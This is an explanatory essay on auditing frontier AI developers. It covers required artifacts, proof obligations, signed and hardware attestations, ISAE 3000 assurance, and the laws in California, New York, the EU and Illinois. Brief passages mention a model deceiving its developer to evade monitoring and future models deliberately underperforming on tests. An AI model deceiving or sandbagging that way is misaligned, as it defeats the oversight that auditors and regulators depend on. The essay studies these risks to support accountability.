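# Third-party auditing of AI systems through required artifacts, proof obligations and signed attestations

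## What an audit regime asks a developer to produce, prove and sign

An audit of an AI system is a structured check of its developer's claims or practices against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. An audit regime is the set of rules for which documents and records the developer must produce, which claims it must prove, who signs, and who does the checking. Financial reporting has worked under such rules for decades. Lawmakers have begun to write them for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

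Audit regimes differ most in who checks the developer. Under self-certification, the developer declares that it meets the requirements, and the declaration counts without an outside check beforehand. A third-party auditor is neither the developer nor its customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also separates auditing from two activities that are often called auditing. Evaluation measures some property of a model or a company, and verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. A benchmark score is therefore an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit when a qualified party assesses it against a claim or a standard and reports the result.

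Suppose a developer runs a chatbot behind a safeguard, a classifier that reads each request and blocks those it judges harmful. The developer claims that the safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests. Nobody could check this claim as stated, because it doesn't specify what counts as harmful, which version of the safeguard it covers, or where the requests come from.

### Artifacts, proof obligations and two kinds of attestation

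Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable once four things are fixed: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" isn't auditable because it specifies none of these. An auditable version of the safeguard claim might be: version 4 of the safeguard, at its production settings, lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the requests that version 2 of the harm policy prohibits, for requests drawn at random from a stated pool, at 95% confidence. Making a claim checkable typically narrows it considerably, as it does here.

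The records behind the claim are artifacts, meaning specified things that the developer must produce and keep. Here they would include:

- the harm policy, with its version number, and the guide that graders use to apply it;
- the test requests, with a note of where they came from and how the developer chose them;
- a hash of the safeguard and of the model behind it (a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes), plus the settings, above all the threshold for blocking;
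- a log of every test run, including runs that the developer abandoned or repeated;
- the graders' scores and the calculation that leads from them to the figure in the claim.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says an outsider needs similar material, from exact prompts to scoring rubrics, to repeat a developer's test. The software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a program's components, is a precedent from ordinary software. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the inventory lets a buyer audit a product without reading the source code, and that it spread through a US executive order and government purchasing rules.

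An audit's findings depend on who writes each record. In Zhao's teaching case, a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one such email, the agent's own log shows a confirmation in the chat window, and the mail gateway shows the delivery. But the server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. Because the server's log is complete for the period, this one exception contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, the server's log has been lost, so the verdict is "undecidable" rather than "compliant". If the developer's own test software writes the only record of the safeguard test, there is no second record that could reveal that a miss was deleted.

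A proof obligation is a stated claim that the developer must show to be true, by formal proof or by evidence of an agreed kind, before the requirement counts as met. According to *Attestable Audit* (2026), a proof checker can establish a theorem relative to its stated specification and assumptions, while a verdict from fuzzing (bombarding a program with generated inputs) only records that no failure appeared during the campaign. Tan (2026) stresses in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* that a checker can be perfectly sound for its specification while the specification misses part of the requirement. For example, a developer could prove that its safeguard blocks every request containing a word from a fixed list. The theorem would be true but almost useless, because people can ask for harmful things in words that aren't on the list.

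So the safeguard claim has to rest on testing, and a short calculation shows how much is needed. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer wants the chance of a clean result to be, say, 5% or less if the true rate is as high as 1 in 1,000. Setting 0.999ⁿ = 0.05 gives n of about 2,995. Tan gives the usual shortcut: after n clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n. A single miss raises the required number to about 4,740. The obligation for this claim could then be 3,000 clean trials. It is just as important that the safeguard stays fixed throughout and that the requests are drawn independently from the pool the claim names.

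The word "attestation" causes confusion because it has two meanings. A signed attestation is a statement that a named person signs and answers for. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies this idea to auditors: AI systems may generate the evidence, but a named human issues the opinion and has the authority to withhold it. Remote attestation is a report, signed by a hardware key, that identifies which code ran on a machine. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains why one is useful. The software under suspicion writes every field of its own log, so the log can be well formed and correctly signed even though someone has swapped the model or disabled a safety filter.

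For the safeguard, an executive would sign that the test log is complete and that the company takes responsibility for the figure. A chip would sign that the file with the stated hash is the one that ran. The chip's signature identifies the file, which the executive may not know, but a court can fine only the executive. Neither signature shows whether the 3,000 test requests resemble what users type.

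### Claims about process, properties and outcomes

The safeguard claim describes a property of a system. Developers also make claims about process, such as "our red team tested the safeguard under a written procedure before release, and a manager outside the product team reviewed the results". Regulators mostly care about outcomes, such as "the chatbot contributes to no more than a given number of serious harms a year".

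Process claims are usually the easiest to verify because they concern past events inside one company, which an auditor can check through minutes, tickets and interviews. Much existing law focuses on these claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), for example, summarizes the yearly audit under Illinois's SB 315 as covering compliance with the statute, governance and internal controls (the procedures a company uses to make sure its own rules are followed). But a company can follow a procedure exactly and still run a bad test. Wasi and colleagues make this point about ISO 27001, the widely used information-security standard, which governs how an organization manages security but not how a deployed model behaves. The Frontier Model Forum likewise acknowledges that documentation describes intended design and gives limited insight into real-world performance.

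A property claim needs those same records, since a test result is worth little if nobody knows how the test went. It also requires an inference from the sample to everything outside it. That inference is shaky for a safeguard, because the people sending harmful requests choose them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) assigns model-level audits the question, among others, of whether classifiers reliably block harmful outputs under adversarial conditions. The 3/n bound doesn't cover that case because it assumes random draws, and an attacker who finds one phrasing that works will use it again. Even with random draws, someone who tries 1,000 independent requests against a safeguard with a true miss rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

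Outcome claims also depend on conditions outside the system. If users send 10,000 harmful requests a month and the system misses 1 in 1,000, ten get through. At 10 million requests, 10,000 get through, even though the miss rate is the same. Whether any of those answers leads to harm depends on what the user does next, which the developer rarely sees, and on what the user could have done without the chatbot. A system can also cause harm while working as intended. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, borrow the example of a power plant that produces electricity consistently while polluting its surroundings.

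The ordering has exceptions. For example, "We logged every test run" is a process claim, but it is hard to verify because the log doesn't show runs that nobody entered. To verify it, an auditor needs a second record that someone else keeps and that no run can bypass.

### How accountants attest to someone else's claim

Accountants already have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for checking claims about things other than money. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board keeps it in force for assurance work outside financial statements and sustainability reports, according to its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025). The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) describes an "attestation engagement" among at least three parties: a responsible party, a practitioner who does the examination, and the users who will rely on the report.

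Management first measures the subject against the criteria and makes an assertion. *AT Section 101*, an American counterpart from the PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of public companies, defines an assertion as a declaration about whether the subject conforms to the criteria. Management must take responsibility for the assertion and may not base it solely on the practitioner's work. For the safeguard, the developer therefore needs its own basis for the miss rate it claims, and cannot hire an auditor to find the rate and then announce the auditor's number as its own claim.

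The practitioner next decides whether the job is possible, which requires suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. Under the PCAOB standard, competent people who apply the same criteria should ordinarily get materially similar measurements, and a practitioner should turn down work where the criteria are too subjective or vague for that. "Harmful" could easily be too vague. If two trained graders disagree about whether a request is harmful in 1 case out of 50, their rate of disagreement is 20 times a claimed miss rate of 1 in 1,000.

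Once the practitioner accepts the engagement, the amount of work depends on which of ISAE 3000's two levels of assurance applies. For limited assurance, the practitioner may examine fewer items and rely more on interviews and analysis of the company's figures. The practitioner then gives a negative conclusion, that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is wrong. Reasonable assurance takes more evidence, including tests of any company controls the practitioner plans to rely on. The practitioner then gives a positive opinion that the statement is, "in all material respects, fairly stated". For limited assurance on the safeguard, an auditor might interview the testers and redo the arithmetic. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would probably rerun a sample of the requests, compare the hashes, and try to find test runs missing from the log.

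Practitioners don't usually quantify either level of assurance, and even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty. The 95% in the safeguard claim accounts for chance in sampling, whereas "reasonable" in an auditor's opinion describes how hard the auditor looked for error and deceit. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

A practitioner who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance instead. If the gap is serious enough, the report has to disclaim any conclusion. ISAE 3000 also expects evidence to be less objective when a claim concerns the future. An auditor who has tested controls over a past period may warn readers that the result does not apply to later periods. This is a problem for an AI safeguard that its developer can retune at any time.

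### From the ledger to the model

Auditing expanded from financial accounts to computer systems before it reached AI. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors in the 1950s responded to automated ledgers by keeping their manual procedures and working "around the computer". The Equity Funding scandal of the 1970s and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act pushed companies to build controls into their accounting systems, and auditors then had to examine those systems directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required more attention to financial reporting and fraud.

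Raji and her co-authors, most of them at Google, carried this over to machine learning and added practices from aerospace and medical devices. Their framework has five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), and each produces documents. Auditors write a social impact assessment and interview the engineers. Product teams hand over a model card, which describes a model's intended use and measured performance, and a datasheet on the training data. Adversarial tests follow, and all the documents go into a design history modeled on the one medical device makers must keep.

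They applied the method to invented clients. One wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The datasheet showed that 77.8% of the training faces were aged 45 or under, and the system performed worse in tests for underrepresented groups, so the suggested remedy was to retrain it on more varied faces before launch. For a child abuse screening tool, they thought the audit might well end with the client stalling or cancelling the project.

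These audits were deliberately internal because outside auditors in 2020 could typically only query a finished model, while employees could read the training data and talk to the people who built the system. Raji and colleagues acknowledged that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and that their work can become reputation management.

### What the developer knows

That trade-off between access and independence arises because the AI developer knows far more than anyone who must rely on its word, whether a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a member of the public.

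A developer might claim that its safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests when it actually misses exactly 1 in 1,000. A test of 2,995 requests would still show no misses about 5% of the time. If the developer runs 20 such tests, each on fresh requests, the chance that at least one shows no misses is 64%. If one does, the developer can publish it and withhold the others. This is selective disclosure, and an outsider who sees only the published test cannot detect it, because the prompts are real, the scores are correct and the arithmetic is sound.

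This can go wrong even without outright dishonesty. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. They also expect the market to make things worse, since a careless developer can make the same claim as a careful one at lower cost. Publishing everything would expose the missing runs, but it would also give attackers the test requests and the threshold, and reveal other information that is legitimately secret.

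A developer's claim therefore needs support beyond the developer's own word. The main options are a signed statement that carries a penalty if false, review by an outsider with access to the full log, a requirement that the developer prove the claim before release, and a computation that anyone can check. Some critics argue that governments should not mandate audits until there are standards to audit against.

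## The case for signed self-certification backed by penalties

Under the cheapest of these options, the developer tests its own system, states the result, and pays a penalty if the statement turns out to be false. In the stricter versions, an executive signs the statement. Supporters start from the fact that nobody else knows the system as well as the developer, which is also what makes the developer's word suspect. The team behind a safeguard knows how many times it ran the test and what it changed between runs. An executive can get that answer in an afternoon, while an outside auditor would first have to negotiate access and learn the system, and might still not think to ask.

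Outside review also takes time, and a developer can change a safeguard's blocking threshold at any point. If the audit takes two months, the report may describe a version that is no longer in use. The risk of a leak also grows with each outsider who sees the test requests and the threshold.

This approach relies on penalties instead of inspectors to deter false claims. Suppose a false claim about a safeguard would earn a company some amount G, and the authorities catch one false claim in ten. A company that cares only about money will tell the truth as long as the penalty is more than ten times G, even though most false claims would go undetected. Requiring a signature should strengthen the incentive to be truthful, because the person who signs has to answer for the claim and will presumably want written assurances from subordinates first. Whether executives and companies respond this way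 is an empirical question.

### SB 1047 and the threat of perjury

California nearly made signed self-certification law with State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarizes the March 2024 version of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. If it could, it would have had to certify this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. If it couldn't, it would have had to adopt safeguards and certify its compliance every year, with the signature of its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

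The word "perjury" caused considerable alarm. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Wiener replied that perjury doesn't cover good-faith mistakes, harms from a model or wrong predictions about its performance. Brookings agrees with him on the law, since a perjury conviction in California requires willfully stating something one knows to be false. Under the March version of the bill, a developer that got a safety determination wrong in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

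Perjury requires knowingly swearing to something false. Suppose an executive swears that a safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, based on 3,000 trials without a miss, and a user then finds a phrasing that gets through every time. The executive was wrong but hasn't committed perjury. Swearing that the test log was complete while knowing that the team had left out 19 failed tests would be perjury. But an executive who swears only that "a test of 3,000 requests showed no misses" is telling the truth, even if the 19 failures are never disclosed. So the threat of perjury does very little unless the law also specifies what the statement must cover.

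Brookings mentions a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury clause as a weapon, which was a better argument for opponents than the one about jail for honest mistakes. But the bill dealt with mass casualties, and deliberately lying about protections against them might well deserve criminal punishment. Brookings also notes that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and convict even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove, so neither engineers nor dishonest executives had much reason to fear prison.

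Wiener dropped the penalty of perjury from SB 1047 in August 2024. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains the change from the point of view of a sponsor of the bill, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The certifications became "statements of compliance", which went to the attorney general because the amendments also abolished the Frontier Model Division. The amended bill created no new criminal liability, although existing law on false documents submitted to a public agency still applied. Brookings thought dropping the perjury penalty might not make much difference.

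Another amendment, made in August, probably mattered more. It let the attorney general seek civil penalties from a developer only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety. Brookings, which attributes the request to Anthropic, considers the change a significant loss of protection. The amendment made the signed statement much weaker, since a company would have faced no penalty under the bill's main penalty clause for a lie discovered before anyone was in danger.

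The version of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that the California Legislature passed still placed heavy demands on the officer who signed. The officer's statement was due every year and within 30 days of a model's first release. It had to assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would fail to prevent a catastrophe even if everyone followed it. It also had to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and the outside parties the company relied on. This last requirement was a useful safeguard because an officer who had read a one-page summary instead of the test log would have had to admit it or lie. SB 1047 didn't rely on self-certification alone, since it also required a yearly independent audit and a report signed by the lead auditor.

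Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes the veto statement's call for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which led to an expert working group. The penalty of perjury had been removed from the bill six weeks earlier, so Newsom was hardly rejecting that penalty when he vetoed the bill.

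### What California and New York require now

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's narrower SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, relies on publication and on penalties for the company. It requires no officer's signature and no outside audit.

Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk that covers, among other things, how they decide that a capability is dangerous, what they do about it, how they use outside assessors, and how they protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must publish a transparency report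 that summarizes their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments of risks from internal use of their models.

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

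The ban on false statements comes closest to the theory of self-certification. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as through a biological weapon. The ban would therefore cover a developer that misreports how often its safeguard misses bioweapons requests, but generally not one that misreports the same figure for harassment.

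Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones are banned from making false statements but face no fine for doing so. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the good-faith exemption and the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the changes that narrowed the bill in the legislature. If the authorities caught one false statement in ten, a $1 million fine on its own would deter only lies worth less than $100,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. Fines for several violations could add up, though, and a public lawsuit does harm beyond the fine.

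New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally tougher. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the original article with one that follows SB 53 closely, often word for word. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

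| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's signed statement of compliance | Yearly | None | None |
| Independent audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty for a developer | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
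| In force from | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

New York goes further than California in some ways. The 72 hours start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so investigating slowly doesn't postpone the deadline. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety, but a company that leaves false information in it uncorrected can owe $1,000 a day. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation, without new legislation, which is perhaps the most consequential difference. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

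### Promises that the company writes and can rewrite

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard and holds a company only to its own promises. A developer could declare the risks unimportant, publish a framework that requires essentially nothing, and comply with it perfectly. It can also replace any promise that becomes inconvenient. Nobody routinely checks compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk in a model already on the market has no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

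If a company's framework promises not to release a model unless its safeguard gets through 3,000 fresh trials without a miss, and the safeguard misses one on Monday, the statute's wording would let the company change the rule to "no more than five misses" and release the model on Tuesday. The company would then have 30 days to publish the new rule with a justification. An attentive reader might notice sooner, because the transparency report is due at release and has to summarize the steps the company took under its framework. A court might also find it misleading to leave the old rule online in the meantime, but no one can count on that.

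Defenders of SB 53 can answer that a public promise creates a liability that a private one doesn't. Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that the law holds companies to their commitments. A company that breaks its own framework owes a penalty even if no harm follows, which goes further than the final SB 1047 did. Rewriting a promise also exposes the company to scrutiny, because it must publish its reasons, and journalists and competitors can compare the two versions.

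The promise also helps whistleblowers, which is probably the best part of the reply. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report to the attorney general or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the statute. An engineer may find the danger very hard to judge. But breaking the framework violates the statute, so the engineer is also protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company promised a complete test log and left out 19 tests. If the company retaliates, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A company that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted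 information for five years, so investigators usually have records to request.

Signed self-certification works only if companies make commitments specific enough that someone could show they were broken. No employee can report a violation of "we test our safeguards rigorously", for example. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring protocols objective and detailed enough for a third party to easily tell whether the developer had followed them. SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each topic, and New York's requirement is slightly better because the description must be "in detail". The ban on false statements may even encourage vagueness. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that companies will find it safest not to discuss catastrophic risk at all. The mandatory reports prevent complete silence, but companies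 can fill them with statements too vague to prove false.

The whistleblower argument is also weaker in New York, because the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section and employees there would have to rely on general employment law. In California, the attorney general will publish anonymized yearly reports drawn from whistleblower disclosures from 2027 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). These reports should give some sign of how well the channel works.

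Some of the people who shaped these laws seem to share the objection. Newsom's working group, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, concluded that transparency alone is insufficient and cited the tobacco industry as a reason for independent verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation had called the original RAISE Act a better model because it required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but the amendment removed that standard. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who introduced the amendment, followed it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 10456, which would set minimum standards for the frameworks. Another of his Senate bills would have third parties verify that developers follow them. Illinois has already mandated yearly audits.

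### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

A company can certify itself against rules that someone else wrote. The EU AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, covering matters such as data quality, accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, and lets the providers of most such systems judge for themselves whether they comply. The high-risk category includes listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, as well as AI safety components in regulated products. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because people can misuse it, but a version sold for ranking job applicants normally would be.

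The provider of that version would follow the internal-control procedure in the act's *Annex VI*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. It first prepares technical documentation. Under this year's amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this documentation must show that the system meets the requirements and give authorities the information they need to judge this for themselves. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form. The provider then checks its own quality management system, compares the documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

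If everything is in order, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles. Under the article on the declaration, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance by drawing up the declaration and must keep it up to date. No outsider needs to see the declaration or the work behind it before the product goes on sale. Authorities can ask for it afterwards, and the act provides for fines if a company gives them incorrect or misleading information.

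Two groups of systems can require an outside assessor, called a notified body. One is biometric systems, such as face recognition. According to *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an explanatory guide, providers of these systems can use internal control if they have applied harmonised standards, the official technical specifications for meeting the act's requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body.

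The other group, AI in products such as medical devices, follows the assessment rules that already apply to the product. If those rules let a manufacturer skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, it may do so only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The 2026 amendments add that a manufacturer doesn't need an outside assessor merely because its product contains a high-risk AI system.

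This arrangement answers half of the complaint about SB 53. The legislation sets the standard, so a provider can't lower it by publishing a new framework, but the provider still judges whether it has met that standard.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk obligations were due on August 2, 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those in products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that late technical standards, and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks, made the burden heavier than lawmakers expected. Supporters of self-certification can fairly cite this as evidence that outside assessment takes years to organize, but the missing standards hurt self-assessment too. Until they exist, the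 company that ranks job applicants has to decide for itself what level of accuracy is "appropriate" before it can sign that its system has reached that level.

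## The case for independent auditors with access to unpublished information

The company that ranks job applicants sets the accuracy its system must reach and also decides whether the system has reached it. An independent auditor would take over at least the second decision. Brundage and colleagues argue in detail that auditors should have that job and should see material that the public can't. Many of the coauthors work for organizations that already assess AI models or could sell audits, such as METR and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in the conclusion. Their argument still holds up fairly well, although testing without access to unpublished material can do more than they suggest.

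### Why publication falls short

SB 53 already makes large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments. According to Brundage and colleagues, readers can rarely tell from public information the precise conditions of a test, whether the result holds under other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. In the case of the safeguard, the company withheld the 19 failed tests. A longer report wouldn't help, because the same company would write it and could leave them out again.

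An auditor can read the full log under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion, much as financial auditors do with a company's books. This keeps the log away from attackers, but readers must then rely on the auditor instead of the developer. That is an improvement only if the auditor is competent and honest, which readers have reason to doubt when the developer pays for the audit.

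Outsiders have sometimes found serious faults without special access. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recall in *SB 813* (2026), their analysis of a California auditing bill, that Twitter users noticed in 2020 that the site's photo-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones. Twitter later confirmed the bias. A researcher could similarly test a chatbot's safeguard by sending it 3,000 harmful requests. If 30 got through, that would disprove the developer's claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 do, regardless of what the developer's log contained.

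But this kind of testing is better at refuting a claim than confirming one. The developer can close the researcher's account after the first hundred requests. It may also keep its most dangerous models for internal use, or sell versions with weaker safeguards to selected customers, and the researcher can't query either. Brundage and colleagues add that developers already withhold details of how someone might use a model to build a biological weapon, and that future models might deliberately underperform on tests. They expect unpublished information to become more important.

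Some evidence suggests that access helps. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Both are government bodies, so their record is weak evidence about private auditors. No one knows how many of those problems the companies' own teams would have caught.

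An audit also takes money and staff time, so a company that volunteers for one may be at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Brundage and colleagues therefore want wide participation. They propose that governments require audits from their AI suppliers, and they expect insurers to want audit results before covering a developer. They also propose a body modeled on the PCAOB that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation.

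### Why the company needs an audit as well as the model

Even if the safeguard passes 3,000 fresh trials, no test of the classifier would reveal whether the company's own engineers use the same model with the safeguard switched off, whether a thief could copy the model and run it without any safeguard, or whether a product manager could lower the blocking threshold without asking anyone.

Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, meaning that someone examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. The auditors they propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. For each, the auditor would check the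 company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The breadth is also a risk, since an auditor can spend months on meeting minutes and organization charts without ever sending the safeguard a request. Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by letting auditors define their own measures instead of only validating the ones the company picked. For the safeguard, this would probably matter more than any interview, because an auditor who writes new harmful requests can find out whether the developer's 3,000 were unusually easy.

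### The four AI Assurance Levels

An "independent audit" could mean a week spent reviewing the company's slides or a year with access to its servers. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) classify audits by how much the auditor takes on trust.

AAL-1 matches the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can assess mainly the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more unpublished material, depends less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. They consider AAL-2 a realistic near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

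AAL-3 and AAL-4 rely on progressively fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organizationally feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund the research needed to make them feasible.

To check the safeguard, an AAL-1 auditor might read the test log and rerun some of the requests, while assuming that the log is complete and that the tested version is the one on sale. An AAL-2 auditor might also interview the testers and compare the log with the company's records of computing jobs, which could expose the 19 missing runs. But a company determined to deceive could have run the failed tests on rented machines that appear in none of its records. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out that possibility, which nobody can do today.

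A developer may also refuse to show the auditor something, and the refusal is evidence. It is stronger evidence when honest developers rarely refuse. Suppose 20 developers in 100 have failed tests to hide and 12 of them refuse to show their logs, while 8 of the 80 honest developers also refuse because they fear leaks. A developer that refuses then has a 60% chance of hiding failed tests, up from 20% before the auditor asked. If only 2% of the honest developers refused, the chance would be about 88%.

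Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read sensitive files on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or that an AI system could summarize material too sensitive to share. Refusing access looks worse when these safer arrangements are available, because the company can no longer credibly cite confidentiality as its reason.

A refusal should also change the auditor's report. ISAE 3000 bars accountants from switching to limited assurance because they can't get enough evidence. By the same logic, a company that withholds its log during an AAL-2 audit shouldn't receive a clean AAL-1 report that omits the reason.

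### Illinois requires a yearly audit

In early July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which contains the first American mandate for independent audits of frontier developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the audit as the significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Most of the rest of the act follows California's SB 53.

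The audit duty applies to large frontier developers, defined by the same computing power and revenue thresholds as in SB 53. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later. A company that first qualifies after that has 90 days before the duty applies.

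The Illinois duty to write and follow a safety framework begins on the same day as the audit duty, so the first auditors will have little history of compliance with the Illinois law to examine, though they can at least look at two years of frameworks written for California. The statute sets a deadline for publishing the audit report once the company has it, but no deadline for finishing the audit.

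The auditor must have people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although few such standards exist yet for AI. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The company must grant access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may forbid notes, which will make it harder for auditors to show how they reached their conclusions.

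The statute limits the audit to compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and audits, although Cooley describes it as covering compliance with the act. The duty to report safety incidents and the protection of whistleblowers are outside that section. An auditor would therefore check whether the company has followed its procedure for responding to incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether it reported them to the state.

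Two duties in the audited section could lead an auditor to examine the model itself. The company must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as under SB 53. If the company promises in its framework that the safeguard misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor can hardly confirm compliance without examining the miss rate. But if it promises only "regular testing", proof that tests took place may be enough. SB 315 provides the routine check that SB 53 lacks, but leaves the company free to make promises that are easy to keep.

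The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend any improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge have real power. It must also name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose conflicts of interest, and describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. A refusal of access should show up in the description of that information, although the statute doesn't explicitly require the auditor to list what the company withheld.

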